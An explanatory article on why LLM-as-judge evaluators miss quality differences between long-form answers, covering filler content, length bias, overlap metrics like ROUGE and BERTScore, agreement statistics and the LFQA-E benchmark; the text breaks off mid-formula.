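# Why language-model judges miss differences between long answers

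## Long answers, extra material and how automatic judges compare them

Large language models now do much of the grading of other language models. A developer who wants to know which of two models explains things better can send both models' answers to an LLM judge, a third language model prompted or trained to score or compare answers. Cost is a large part of the appeal. In *A Critical Evaluation of Evaluations for Long-form Question Answering*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2023) hired specialists in seven fields to choose the better of two answers. The specialists needed 15 to 30 minutes for each question, and 260 judgments cost 845 dollars. An LLM judge returns a verdict within seconds. But LLM judges often fail to penalize irrelevant or repeated text, and they often miss small differences in quality that human raters notice.

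Both problems concern long-form answers, which run to a paragraph or more and respond to questions that a single fact cannot settle, such as "Why does bread go stale?" Some researchers define these answers by length and others by the depth of the explanation. In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) define them by the question, which must express a single need for information that takes several sentences of explanation, reasoning or description to meet. They reject length as the deciding test because one question can have correct answers of very different lengths. Their definition excludes requests for personal advice, for a poem or for code alone.

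A program can grade the question about France by looking for the word "Paris". This doesn't work for the question about bread, because two good explanations may share hardly any phrases. Evaluators usually compare the answer with a reference answer that experts have checked. Overlap metrics use a formula to measure how similar the two are. ROUGE counts shared words, and BERTScore compares numerical representations of words. Xu and colleagues consider the huge range of valid answers to any one question a major limitation of such metrics.

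A high overlap score does not guarantee that the text answers the question. *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (Xu, Li and Choi, 2022) examined answers from a then-leading question-answering system. The system's answers scored 23.19 on one version of ROUGE, against 21.28 for human answers to the same questions. Yet crowdworkers rejected 78 of 193 question-answer pairs from the system as invalid, and in 60 of those cases at least two workers found no valid answer in the text.

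### What long answers contain

The same study is the best starting point for the problem of extra material because it mainly examined what each sentence does in a long answer. The researchers used three collections. ELI5 contains answers by users of the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five". The WebGPT answers come from trained writers who searched the web first. Natural Questions pairs Google queries with existing Wikipedia paragraphs. Linguistics students labeled each of 3,916 sentences with one of six roles.

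| Role | What the sentence does | ELI5 | WebGPT | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer summary | States the main content of the answer | 28% | 35% | 35% |
| Answer | Explains or elaborates on the summary | 30% | 28% | 21% |
| Example | Gives a real or hypothetical case | 13% | 8% | 5% |
| Auxiliary information | Adds related material that the question did not ask for | 18% | 26% | 39% |
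| Organizational sentence | Announces how the answer will proceed | 1% | 3% | 0.4% |
| Miscellaneous | Names a source, limits the scope, expresses a feeling | 10% | 0% | 0.1% |

Across all three collections, auxiliary information makes up about 23 percent of the sentences. (The paper's total row shows 11 percent, but the figures for auxiliary information and examples are swapped in that row.) Wikipedia paragraphs contain the most, which makes sense because they weren't written to answer the question.

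The study defines auxiliary information as background or related material that a reader could delete and still have the whole answer. For example, one Wikipedia paragraph in the data answers a question about the difference between purple and violet, and its sentence on surveys that link purple with royalty, magic, mystery and piety is auxiliary. The students sometimes disagreed about which sentences were auxiliary. Most of them labelled the statement that purple lies between blue and red as part of the answer, but one labelled it auxiliary. When one student chose "answer" for a sentence, another chose "auxiliary" about one time in five. An LLM judge that overlooks background is therefore failing at a task on which trained people also disagree.

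Auxiliary content, in the wider sense relevant to LLM judges, is any material that could be cut from an answer without losing anything the question asks for. It includes background, as well as off-topic text and repetition, which have no separate roles in the scheme above. Background may help a beginner but bore an expert. Potluri, Xu and Choi (2023) make this point about readers who already know a field in *Concise Answers to Complex Questions*, and found that over 90 percent of the ELI5 answers they studied could be adequately shortened by at least one summarization system. Off-topic text and repetition are much harder to justify than background.

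Poddar, Koley and colleagues (2025), in *Brevity is the soul of sustainability*, separated these kinds of text in 500 responses from ten language models. Only about 42 percent of the text was what they call the minimal answer. Helpful additions made up about 21 percent and irrelevant text about 18 percent, and the rest was explanations, polite phrases and redundant text. The two annotators disagreed most about redundancy, which was often intertwined with the answer. These shares do not transfer well to long-form answers from current models, because the questions were mostly short factual ones and some of the older models produced large amounts of unrelated text.

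Newer models still write more than the question needs. In *When LLMs Over-Answer*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 19 engineers assess answers to 363 questions about hardware description languages, which are used to specify digital circuits. For each question, the engineers saw a human answer that the questioner had accepted and an answer from one of four models, among them GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3.1. They flagged 65.7 percent of the models' answers as redundant and 69.1 percent as verbose, compared with 4.4 and 5.8 percent of the human answers. The questionnaire showed which answer came from a model, so the engineers' expectations may explain part of the gap, but hardly all of it. "Redundant" was also a broad label, since much of the redundancy consisted of alternative solutions where one would do.

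### Scores, choices and what the judge has to go on

In pointwise scoring, an LLM judge sees one answer and gives it a score, say from 1 to 10. In pairwise comparison, it sees two answers and picks the better one. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (Chen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) adds listwise ranking, in which the judge puts a set of answers in order. Pointwise scores for two answers to the same question also imply a pairwise verdict, either a preference for the higher-scoring answer or a tie if the scores are equal. In pairwise comparison, the verdict may depend on which answer comes first, so Chen and colleagues run every pair in both orders and average the results.

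Pairwise comparisons differ in whether they allow ties. The specialists hired by Xu and colleagues had to pick a winner, although they could mark a decision as difficult. *LFQA-E* (Fan, Ling and colleagues, 2024) let both people and LLM judges declare a tie. Without that option, a judge that detects no difference between two answers must still pick one, and on balanced pairs it will be right about half the time by chance. Allowing ties lets the judge report that it found no difference, and the experimenter can then check whether people found one.

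Chen and colleagues compare four settings, in which the judge receives no help, a rubric, a reference answer, or both. A rubric is a written list of criteria for judging an answer. The reference answer supplies the key points, which are the pieces of information a good answer must contain. With only a reference, the judge can check for the key points but has no guidance on how to treat anything else in the answer. A rubric can provide that guidance, but only if it includes a criterion for irrelevant or repeated text.

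### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually test an LLM judge by comparing its verdicts with human labels. Suppose that people and a judge have compared the same ten pairs of answers, each pair consisting of an answer A and an answer B, with ties allowed:

| | Judge chose A | Judge chose B | Judge chose tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| People chose A (5 pairs) | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| People chose B (3 pairs) | 0 | 3 | 0 |
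| People chose tie (2 pairs) | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The simplest measure is agreement, or accuracy, which is the share of pairs on which the two verdicts match. Here it is (4 + 3 + 0) / 10, or 0.70. The judge never chose a tie, which this respectable-looking score does not show.

Macro-F1 exposes this by scoring each verdict separately. Precision is the share of the times the judge gave a verdict that the human label matched, and recall is the share of the times humans gave it that the judge did too. F1 combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). For A, precision and recall are both 4/5, so F1 is 0.80. For B, precision is 3/5 and recall is 3/3, so F1 is 0.75. For ties, F1 is 0. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the three, about 0.52. Because every verdict has equal weight, a judge that never declares a tie loses a third of the possible score, however rare ties are.

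Cohen's kappa corrects for luck. A judge that answered "A" every time would agree with people on five of these ten pairs without reading anything. To estimate how much agreement chance alone would produce, kappa multiplies the two sides' rates for each verdict and adds up the products: 0.5 × 0.5 for A, 0.3 × 0.5 for B and 0.2 × 0 for ties, which makes 0.40. The formula is then

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

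and the result is (0.70 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.40) = 0.50. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and negative values are worse than chance.

Raw agreement and kappa can be similar or very different. Hu and colleagues found 91.5 percent raw agreement and a kappa of 0.84 when a second annotator relabelled part of their data. In the study of sentence roles, crowdworkers checking the system's answers agreed 99 percent of the time on whether a question was nonsensical, but Fleiss's kappa, a version for more than two raters, was 0. Only about 1 percent of the questions received that label, so near-unanimous agreement was expected by chance. Jahan and colleagues therefore use Gwet's AC1, a coefficient that is more stable when one label dominates.

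Human experts also disagree about which answer is better. In the study by Xu and colleagues, two specialists who judged the same pair agreed about 80 percent of the time, and Fleiss's kappa ranged from 0.40 in economics to 0.65 in history. Xu and colleagues argue that experts disagree because they weigh the qualities of an answer differently, not because they are careless, and that a single verdict on "overall quality" hides this difference. An LLM judge that agrees with the human labels 75 percent of the time may therefore be close to the highest agreement achievable, or well short of it, depending on who produced the labels.

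### Three ways to go wrong

An invented example helps distinguish three behaviours that are easy to confuse. The question is "Why does bread go stale?", and a good answer has two key points: starch forms crystals again after baking, and water moves out of the crumb. The example answers are shorter than real long-form answers, but the logic is the same.

- **Answer 1:** After baking, the starch in the crumb slowly forms crystals again, which makes the bread firm. Water also moves from the crumb into the crust.
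- **Answer 2:** Answer 1 word for word, followed by: "People have baked bread for thousands of years. Rye grows well in cold climates. So the starch forms crystals, and water moves into the crust."
- **Answer 3:** After baking, water moves from the crumb into the crust. The crumb then feels dry and firm, and the crust is no longer crisp.

Suppose an LLM judge gives Answer 1 a score of 7 out of 10. If Answer 2 also gets 7, the judge is insensitive to the filler. If Answer 2 gets 8, the judge shows a length preference, a tendency to favour the longer answer when the extra length adds no quality. If Answer 3 gets 7, the judge has missed a difference in quality, since Answer 3 leaves out the starch. In pairwise comparison, the corresponding results are a tie between Answers 1 and 2, a win for Answer 2 over Answer 1, and a tie between Answers 1 and 3.

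A judge that fails in one way may not fail in another. If it scores the three answers 7, 7 and 4, it penalises the missing key point but not the filler. Scores of 7, 5 and 7 show the reverse. Researchers can look for each behaviour with a perturbation test, which edits an answer in a known way and checks how the verdict changes. For example, they could turn Answer 1 into Answer 2 or delete the sentence about starch.

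Whether equal scores for Answers 1 and 2 are a mistake depends on the stated criterion. If the judge's task is to check for key points, 7 is right for both answers because both contain them. If the rubric asks for a concise answer, Answer 2 should score lower. Many evaluations don't say whether to penalise extra material, or choose to be lenient about it. Fan and colleagues' prompt tells the judge to choose the answer closer to the reference in content and includes no penalty for additions. Human raters for *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering* (2025) concentrated on correctness and informativeness, and an answer can do well on both and still be too long.

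People also disagree about how much extra length should count against an answer. Xu and colleagues read 50 written justifications from their specialists and 50 from crowdworkers in an earlier project. The specialists named completeness as a deciding factor 12 times and the crowdworkers 6 times, while the crowdworkers were far more likely to name conciseness. The two groups had judged different questions, so the comparison is only rough. The engineers who found most of the models' answers verbose still preferred them for readability on 58.3 percent of the questions, compared with 35.1 percent for the human answers.

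A test of whether a judge penalizes filler is therefore fair only if the judge has been told to treat filler as a fault. A preference for longer answers is harder to excuse. A judge might reasonably give some credit for background that helps a beginner, but the last sentence of Answer 2 only repeats what the answer has already explained, so it deserves no extra point under any sensible criterion.

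## How answer length moves overlap metrics and LLM scores

An overlap metric is a formula, so researchers can calculate how filler or a missing key point will change its score. To learn how these affect an LLM judge's scores, they have to collect the scores and compare them with human ratings, and the results are harder to interpret.

### The formulas

ROUGE-1 compares single words. Let m be the number of words that the answer shares with the reference answer, a the number of words in the answer, and r the number of words in the reference. A word that occurs three times in the answer but once in the reference counts as one match. Then

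precision = m / a

recall = m / r

F1 combines the two in the same way as it does for a judge's verdicts, and here it simplifies to

F1 = 2m / (a + r)

Precision is the share of the answer's words that have a match in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference's words that the answer covers. ROUGE began as a recall measure for summaries (the R stands for "recall-oriented"), but F1 versions are common.

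ROUGE-L accounts for word order by replacing m with the length of the longest common subsequence, which is the longest series of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, even with other words in between. Suppose the reference is "starch forms crystals and water leaves the crumb" and the answer is "water leaves the crumb and starch forms crystals". All eight words match, so ROUGE-1 gives an F1 of 1. The longest common subsequence is "water leaves the crumb", so ROUGE-L gives 2 × 4 / (8 + 8), or 0.50, although the two sentences mean the same thing.

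In *BERTScore* (2019), Zhang, Kishore and colleagues replaced exact matches with degrees of similarity. A language model such as BERT turns each token (a word or a piece of a word) into a list of numbers that depends on the surrounding text. The similarity of two tokens is the cosine of the angle between their lists, which is 1 when the lists point in the same direction. Each token is then paired with the most similar token in the other text. With a and r now counting tokens,

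precision = (1 / a) × the sum, over all answer tokens, of the highest similarity to any reference token

recall = (1 / r) × the sum, over all reference tokens, of the highest similarity to any answer token

and F1 combines the two as before. Zhang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with the reference "people like foreign cars". Two older word-matching metrics prefer "people like visiting places abroad" to "consumers prefer imported cars", because it repeats more of the reference's words. BERTScore can give credit for the likeness between "foreign" and "imported".

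Zhang and colleagues tested BERTScore on machine translations and image captions, which are much shorter than long-form answers. According to the PyPI page *PyTorch implementation of BERT score*, the program cuts off any text beyond 510 tokens when it uses BERT or similar models. Anything after roughly the first 380 English words, whether a key point or filler, therefore has no effect on the score.

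Raw BERTScores also fall in a narrow range. *RECOM* (2026), a study of metrics for open-ended Reddit questions, found raw F1 scores between 0.853 and 0.866 for answers compared with their own references. Random pairings scored 0.842. Zhang and colleagues suggest subtracting the score b that random pairs receive and dividing by 1 − b. If b is *RECOM*'s random score of 0.842, a raw 0.866 becomes about 0.15. Rescaling makes the scores easier to read but doesn't change how answers rank.

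### Why filler can cost more than a missing point

Suppose a 40-word answer shares 24 words with a 40-word reference. One edit adds 40 words of filler, including two more matches. Another edit instead deletes a decisive five-word clause from the original answer, which contained three of the matching words.

| Version of the answer | Words | Shared words | Precision | Recall | ROUGE-1 F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
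| Original | 40 | 24 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| With 40 words of filler | 80 | 26 | 0.325 | 0.65 | 0.43 |
| Without the decisive clause | 35 | 21 | 0.60 | 0.525 | 0.56 |

Padding the answer lowers its F1 by 0.17, even though nothing has been removed, while deleting the decisive clause lowers it by only 0.04. Neither recall nor precision alone would solve this, because padding raises recall from 0.60 to 0.65, and deleting the clause leaves precision at 0.60 (21 out of 35 instead of 24 out of 40).

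ROUGE-1 gives every word the same weight. If someone changes "starch forms crystals" to "starch loses crystals", the explanation becomes wrong, but F1 falls only from 0.60 to 0.575 because the answer loses a single match. Adding forty words of accurate, helpful explanation would lower F1 as much as adding forty words of filler if both had equally few matches with the reference.

BERTScore has the same structure, so filler lowers its precision and a missing clause lowers its recall. Both effects tend to be smaller, because even unrelated tokens have fairly high similarity.

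### What early tests of ROUGE found

In *Hurdles to Progress in Long-form Question Answering* (2021), Krishna, Roy and Iyyer showed how little a high ROUGE-L score can mean. They built a system that led the public leaderboard for the Reddit questions in ELI5, and then compared its score with those of some deliberately useless answers. These are the ROUGE-L scores on the validation questions, multiplied by 100:

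| Answer | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| RAG, an earlier question-answering system | 16.1 |
| A random answer to some other question | 16.2 |
| BART + DPR, another earlier system | 18.5 |
| The question itself, copied five times | 20.0 |
| The longest human answer | 21.2 |
| The new system's answer | 24.4 |

Copying the question beat both earlier systems. On a separate set of test questions it still beat RAG, though not BART + DPR.

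ROUGE-L also wrongly ranked the new system above the human answers. When volunteers compared the two without knowing which was which, they chose the human answer in 68 percent of 203 judgments and the system's in 14 percent, with ties in the rest. The human answers were at some disadvantage because the metric compared them with other replies in the same Reddit thread, and writers there can read earlier replies and may avoid repeating them. But that doesn't explain why a repeated question would score higher than a working system.

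The volunteers, mostly graduate students in computer science, said afterwards that both answers were often fluent but that one eventually wandered off topic. They found pairs especially hard to judge when part of an answer was correct and the rest repeated or contradicted itself.

Krishna and colleagues then tested length by cutting their system's answers short. The first tenth of each answer, about 18 tokens, scored 17.4. The first half scored 23.4, and the full answers, at about 187 tokens, scored 24.4. When they repeated the first tenth until it reached the full length, the score rose from 17.4 to 18.2.

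The formula for F1, 2m / (a + r), explains both this result and the sharp drop from padding in the worked example. Extra words raise F1 when the share of them that adds a new match is greater than half the current F1. In the worked example, F1 was 0.60, so the threshold was 0.30, but only 2 of the 40 filler words matched, a share of 0.05. At a score of about 0.20, typical of ELI5, the threshold is 0.10, so one new match in every ten added words is enough to break even. Common words such as "the" and "is" can supply many of those matches. Repetition can help under ROUGE-L because words that were in the wrong order the first time may fit the sequence when repeated. The rule is only approximate for the ELI5 leaderboard, which keeps an answer's best score against several references, but it explains why padding can help weak answers and hurt strong ones.

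The length of the reference matters too. A 200-word answer can match many more words in a 300-word reference than in a 50-word one. *L-Eval* (2023), a benchmark for models that read long documents, found word-matching metrics so sensitive to reference length that it told the models how many words the reference contained. In *RECOM* the references were about as long as the answers, and length explained little of the gap between real and random pairings. The median share of variation it explained was 1.4 percent for BLEU, a word-matching metric from machine translation, and 7 percent for BERTScore F1. *RECOM* recommends also reporting scores statistically corrected for length when reference and answer lengths differ by more than a factor of two.

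More recent models often exceed that factor. *MÖVE* (2026), a benchmark for the German public sector, found that BERTScore tended to fall as outputs grew longer than their references (a correlation of −0.37). Mistral Large 3 came first overall but 16th on BERTScore. The problem was limited to 6 of the 39 models, whose outputs averaged more than three times the reference length. *MÖVE* also used an LLM judge to reduce each text to a list of claims and computed F1 on those claims. That score showed almost no relation to length, because the judge dropped the filler and condensed verbose outputs to about as many claims as shorter ones.

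### Experts' choices and the longer answer

Xu and colleagues asked whether any automatic metric could predict which of two answers their specialists preferred. Guessing would be right 50 percent of the time, and the specialists agreed with each other 80 percent of the time. ROUGE matched the specialists' choice in 58 percent of pairs and BERTScore in 57 percent. Always picking the longer answer did better, at 68 percent.

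They also trained two language models on thousands of earlier human choices between answers. These early LLM judges reached 67 and 69 percent, about the same as the rule of picking the longer answer. With only 129 pairs, the margin of error is about eight percentage points either way, so the exact order of these methods is uncertain. Still, none of them came close to the specialists' agreement with one another. Overlap metrics also fall short of human raters on LFQA-E.

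Results on larger, older collections of human choices varied. In 1,923 comparisons between answers from versions of WebGPT, an OpenAI system that searched the web, raters preferred the longer answer 57 percent of the time, while ROUGE picked their choice 53 percent of the time and BERTScore 51 percent. In 419 comparisons of human and model answers from the study by Krishna and colleagues, ROUGE picked the raters' choice only 43 percent of the time, worse than guessing. When raters compared human answers with WebGPT's for coherence alone, they preferred the shorter one 62 percent of the time.

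The specialists may have preferred longer answers because they valued completeness, and a complete answer usually needs more words. Still, always picking the longer answer would have matched their choices in 68 percent of pairs, so an LLM judge with the same agreement rate would have shown no more skill than that baseline.

### One set of answers, scored by metrics, models and people

In *An Empirical Study of Evaluating Long-form Question Answering*, Xian, Fan and colleagues evaluated the same answers with overlap metrics, LLM judges and human raters. Seven language models, all small or old by current standards, answered 750 questions from three datasets: ASQA (ambiguous factual questions), ANTIQUE (open-ended questions from Yahoo! Answers) and WikiEval (factual questions based on Wikipedia pages). After the researchers removed refusals and other invalid responses, 5,236 answers remained.

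People rated 2,079 of these answers: 343 from ASQA, 1,386 from ANTIQUE and 350 from WikiEval. They gave 4,158 ratings, which works out to one for correctness and one for informativeness per answer. There was apparently no second rater, so agreement between raters is unknown.

The researchers measured agreement mainly with Spearman's correlation, which compares two rankings. On the paper's scale, 100 means that the evaluator and the people ranked the answers in the same order, 0 means no relation, and negative values mean that the orders tend to be reversed. The table shows the "Average" that the paper reports for each evaluator. The number in brackets is the plain mean of the seven correlations that the paper lists above that average, one for each model that wrote answers.

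| Evaluator | ASQA | ANTIQUE | WikiEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 11.4 (17.8) | −7.9 (5.7) | 55.8 (56.7) |
| BERTScore | 16.2 (20.1) | −24.4 (2.3) | 55.5 (56.2) |
| GPT judge, general prompt | 42.0 (40.5) | 83.0 (61.0) | 51.4 (47.9) |
| GPT judge, fine-grained prompt | 55.0 (54.9) | 85.2 (70.6) | 49.0 (46.0) |

The reported averages cannot be plain means of the seven models' correlations. On ANTIQUE, BERTScore's average is −24.4, but its lowest correlation is −9.8. The average for the judge with the fine-grained prompt is 85.2, above its highest correlation of 83.9. The most likely explanation is that Xian and colleagues pooled the answers from all seven models and calculated a single correlation.

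Pooling different models' answers makes the judge's task easier. If one model usually writes good answers and another bad ones, a judge can reach a high pooled correlation by telling the two models apart, even if it is poor at ranking the answers of either. With the general prompt, the GPT judge's correlation on ANTIQUE drops from 83.0 to 61.0 when each model's answers are ranked separately. The lower number is the better guide to whether judges notice small differences. It is still far above the correlations for overlap metrics, which show almost no relation to human ratings on ANTIQUE. Overlap metrics do well only on WikiEval, where the questions have fairly definite answers and the wording of a good answer varies less.

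The best-known result is that fine-grained prompts, which give the judge more detailed instructions, raised the correlation on ASQA. For GPT-4o, it rose from 42.0 to 55.0. The gain does not depend on the averaging method, and the correlation rose for six of the seven models, falling only for Solar, from 41.4 to 22.9. With only about 49 rated answers per model, some of these changes are probably noise. The fine-grained prompts helped less on the other datasets. In the paper's averages, the correlation rose about two points on ANTIQUE and fell about two on WikiEval.

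A separate experiment tested nine prompts, each containing some or all of four parts: the task, a description of the data, the output format and the scoring criteria. Leaving out the criteria cut the average improvement in agreement with people from 12.4 points to 5.5 (measured with Kendall's correlation, another comparison of rankings). But the prompt without criteria worked better for Llama 3's answers, and no prompt was best for every model's answers.

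### What happened as the answers got longer

Xian and colleagues sorted the answers into five equal groups by length and compared the groups' scores. ROUGE-L and BERTScore fell as the answers grew longer, as the formula predicts when the extra words bring too few new matches. Krishna and colleagues found the reverse on ELI5.

LLM scores went in the opposite direction. On ASQA and WikiEval, Claude 3.5 gave higher scores to longer answers. Average scores from GPT-4 and Gemini 2.0 stayed fairly stable, but their lowest scores rose, so long answers rarely got very low scores. On ANTIQUE, scores increased with length, and more steeply for the LLM judges than for the human raters. Xian and colleagues conclude that LLM judges, unlike people, are less likely to give low scores to long answers.

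Their paper is inconsistent about this finding. They write in the introduction that LLM-based methods show no significant length bias, but in the conclusion that LLM judges tend to favor longer answers. The results by length group fit the conclusion better, although "favor" is a strong word for GPT-4 and Gemini on the two datasets where their averages barely moved.

The comparison between length groups also cannot show that length itself caused the higher scores. The long and short answers were different texts, often by different models, and the long ones may have covered more key points. The human ratings are a partial check, because better content should have raised them too. On ASQA, however, most human scores were already around 5, so their average had little room to rise, while the judges' scores clustered around 3. This ceiling matters less for the finding about low scores, since people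 could still have given more or fewer of them.

Another possible cause is a difference in instructions. The human raters' definition of informativeness required enough relevant information without excessive redundancy. The criteria in a judge prompt reproduced in the paper define it as sufficient, useful and relevant information. They give more stars for more information and don't mention redundancy. If the judges in the length analysis used similar criteria, part of their leniency toward long answers came from the prompt.

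The study also suggests that when models score close together, a setting unrelated to their answers can change their ranking. Xian and colleagues had GPT-4o score ten models at different settings of temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. On ASQA, average scores ranged from 3.03 to 8.66, and the ranking never changed. On WikiEval, they ranged only from 6.60 to 8.62, and GPT-4o's own rank as an answering model moved from fourth to sixth and then to second as the temperature rose. Xian and colleagues note that giving each answer a single score may miss subtle differences in quality.

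### Newer judges

The judges in that study date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer tests of length preference have had mixed results. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) tested 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of open-ended questions for chat models. Every judge scored below 0.011 on the paper's measure of bias toward length, and 17 scored below 0.005. The paper suggests that this bias has shrunk a great deal over two generations of models, but it used one rubric and one way of measuring length differences, and it warns against assuming that the result holds elsewhere.

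*Teaching and Evaluating LLMs to Reason About Polymer Design Related Tasks* (2026) reports a similar result in a much narrower field. GPT-5's answers were two to four times as long as those of models trained for the field, but an LLM judge did not score them higher for their length. The correlation between length and score was at most 0.15.

*Judging the Judges* (2026) found large differences between judges when one answer in a pair was an expanded version of the other. Llama 3.3-70B scored +0.44 and Gemini 2.5 Pro +0.40, where positive values mean a preference for the longer answer. GPT-4o was close to neutral at −0.04, and Claude Sonnet 4 leaned toward the shorter answer at −0.12. The two 2026 studies of bias used different scales, so their numbers are not directly comparable, but a near-zero result on MT-Bench doesn't guarantee that a judge won't favor padded answers. When the shorter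 answer had instead been cut off, the same five judges picked the complete version in 88 to 100 percent of cases. Llama and Gemini could evidently recognize a more complete answer, but they also favored longer answers when the extra text added nothing.

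## The LFQA-E benchmark of closely matched answers

LFQA-E, a benchmark that Fan and colleagues presented at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, gives an evaluator a question, a reference answer and two complete answers of similar quality. The evaluator must pick the better answer or declare a tie. This is much harder than judging a pair in which one answer breaks off halfway.

The benchmark has 6,130 English pairs on 1,026 questions and 1,193 Chinese pairs on 592 questions, which add up to the 7,323 pairs and 1,618 questions in the paper's abstract. Fan and colleagues give larger totals of 7,649 pairs and 1,625 questions in the abstract on the conference website and in the paper's conclusion, but these don't match the breakdown by language.

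### Where the questions and answers came from

The Chinese questions come from 2024 practice papers for the college entrance examination and from postgraduate entrance examinations. They cover six subjects, including geography and law. Teachers and professors wrote the reference answers. The English questions come from recent ELI5 threads on Reddit, and the top-ranked reply in each thread became the candidate reference answer.

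Two annotators checked every reference, and the researchers discarded any that either annotator found invalid. Agreement between the annotators on these decisions was 0.78 (kappa). A valid reference had to answer the question directly, make sense on its own and contain no clear misinformation, but it could simplify. Fan and colleagues write that the references cover all the key points, which is more plausible for examiners' model answers than for popular Reddit replies. If a Reddit reference leaves out a good point, an answer that includes that point gets no credit for it.

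To make the comparisons difficult, the researchers paired exam answers with similar marks and highly upvoted Reddit replies with similar totals. They also generated answers with Llama-3-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which ranked close together on a public leaderboard. Both models were weak for their time. Answers from stronger models would have been harder for the annotators to tell apart, and so more expensive to label.

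GPT-4o then rewrote the human answers. The exam answers were terse and the Reddit replies contained web links and other clutter, but the instructions went well beyond cleaning up and asked for a "more verbose version" with no new facts. One student had listed "serious soil erosion" among the reasons why the environment of Guizhou province is fragile, and GPT-4o added that it "has caused severe depletion of land resources". The researchers checked 100 rewrites and found only one that had gained a key point. Still, many of the "human" answers in LFQA-E contain padding from a language model, which makes the differences between them harder to see. The English replies seem to have changed less, since one still opens with "Ohhhhh so many ways."

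### How people chose the better answer

Ten annotators, who came from a relevant field or had taken courses in it, compared the answers. They first practiced on 35 examples until they reached 90 percent consistency. For each question, they listed the key points in the reference and marked whether each answer covered them accurately, covered them inaccurately, or left them out. They also noted any additional material and judged whether it was useful. They chose the answer with more key points or more accurate ones, and called a tie if the two were comparable.

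One question in LFQA-E is why drinking water doesn't make the pain of a kidney stone worse. The key point in the reference answer is that more fluid produces more urine, which pushes the stone out. One answer is that the ureters swell to pass the extra fluid, so the stone doesn't get stuck. The other is that the pain does get worse, with a vivid story about being in the hospital. The first answer wins because it contains something close to the key point.

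Under these rules, filler counts very little against an answer. Fan and colleagues introduced ties partly because two answers often cover the reference about equally well while the rest of their content is useless or verbose. The instructions mention staying focused on the question, but the final decision depends on coverage and accuracy. The plain and padded answers in the invented stale-bread example would therefore tie, and a judge that penalized the padding would be wrong. LFQA-E mainly tests whether judges can tell similar answers apart, and a low score on it is weak evidence that a judge is too lenient toward filler.

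Two people judged every pair, with a kappa of about 0.65. Because ties are rare in the data, this corresponds to raw agreement on roughly 81 percent of pairs. Three more annotators with doctorates then matched the labels 79.9 percent of the time on average, so a language-model judge that reached 80 percent would do as well as a qualified person.

LFQA-E's annotators earned $2 per question for four to six comparisons. That is 33 to 50 cents per comparison, much less than the $3.25 per judgment that Xu and colleagues' specialists cost. Judging the entire benchmark with GPT-4o cost about $41.

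### How the evaluators scored

The table shows the percentage of pairs on which each evaluator's verdict matched the label.

| Evaluator | English | Chinese | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| People with doctorates | 83.3 | 76.5 | 79.9 |
| Always the longer answer | 42.8 | 52.6 | 47.7 |
| ROUGE-1 | 55.5 | 49.7 | 52.6 |
| BERTScore | 54.1 | 52.4 | 53.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 57.9 | 53.8 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4o | 61.7 | 53.2 | 57.5 |
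| Auto-J, a small model trained to judge | 66.8 | 51.9 | 59.4 |
| ChatEval, a discussion between several GPT-4o judges | 70.7 | 49.9 | 60.3 |
| o1-mini | 62.9 | 58.9 | 60.9 |
| G-Eval, a vote over repeated GPT-4o verdicts | 68.0 | 55.2 | 61.6 |
| GPT-5 | 64.8 | 60.1 | 62.5 |

Choosing at random between the two answers would score about 47 percent rather than 50, because some pairs are ties. ROUGE scores about six points higher than chance, GPT-4o about ten, GPT-5 about fifteen and people more than 30. These averages weight both languages equally although 84 percent of the pairs are English, but weighting by the number of pairs would barely change the gap between GPT-5 and people.

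In the study by Xu and colleagues, always picking the longer answer matched the specialists' choice in 68 percent of pairs. In the English part of LFQA-E, it succeeds only 42.8 percent of the time, so a judge can't do well there by preferring longer answers. With ties removed, ROUGE is right 57.5 percent of the time in English, but always picking the shorter answer would do about as well, at about 57 percent.

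Few of the judges do well in both English and Chinese. Discussion between several judges, which Fan and colleagues call the most effective method, was the best only in English. In Chinese it scored 49.9 percent, lower than a single GPT-4o judge. Larger models weren't reliably better. Qwen2.5 averaged 60.1 percent with 32 billion parameters and 57.1 percent with 72 billion. FineSurE, which scores an answer claim by claim, reached only 45.4 percent with GPT-4o.

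Accuracy also varied by subject. On the Chinese pairs, GPT-4o scored 62.0 percent in geography and 44.8 percent in psychology. The English breakdown is less trustworthy. Two reward models (models trained to score answers) have identical accuracies in all nine subject groups, and one has a higher overall accuracy than in any group, which is impossible.

Fan and colleagues also ran some of the judges on the older data from Xu and colleagues, where GPT-4o scored 70.0 percent and GPT-5 scored 68.9 percent. They conclude that LFQA-E is the harder benchmark. It probably is, but the older data had no ties, and removing ties from LFQA-E raises GPT-4o's score there to 63.9 percent, which halves the difference between its scores on the two benchmarks. The older set also has only 260 judgments, so the scores on it have a margin of error of nearly six points.

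### Judges almost never declared a tie

On pairs that people had labeled as ties, GPT-4o declared a tie 9.2 percent of the time in English and 14.6 percent in Chinese. These were the best results among the seven judges in this comparison. DeepSeek-V3 managed 1.8 percent in English. Fan and colleagues looked at the judges' outputs and found them too reluctant to call two answers equal. (Pointwise scoring can have the opposite problem, because a coarse scale gives many different answers the same score.)

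People evidently recognized many more ties. The paper doesn't report their accuracy on these pairs separately, but their macro-F1 was 77.7 in English and 68.9 in Chinese. If their F1 for the two winning verdicts was close to their overall accuracy, their F1 for ties must have been roughly 60 in English and 50 in Chinese. A judge that hardly ever declares a tie could not score close to that.

This failure looks dramatic, but it accounts for only a small part of the gap between judges and people. The number of ties can be worked out from evaluators such as ROUGE, which practically never give two answers the same score and so get nearly every tied pair wrong. If t is the share of ties, removing them raises the accuracy of such an evaluator to

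accuracy without ties = accuracy with ties / (1 − t)

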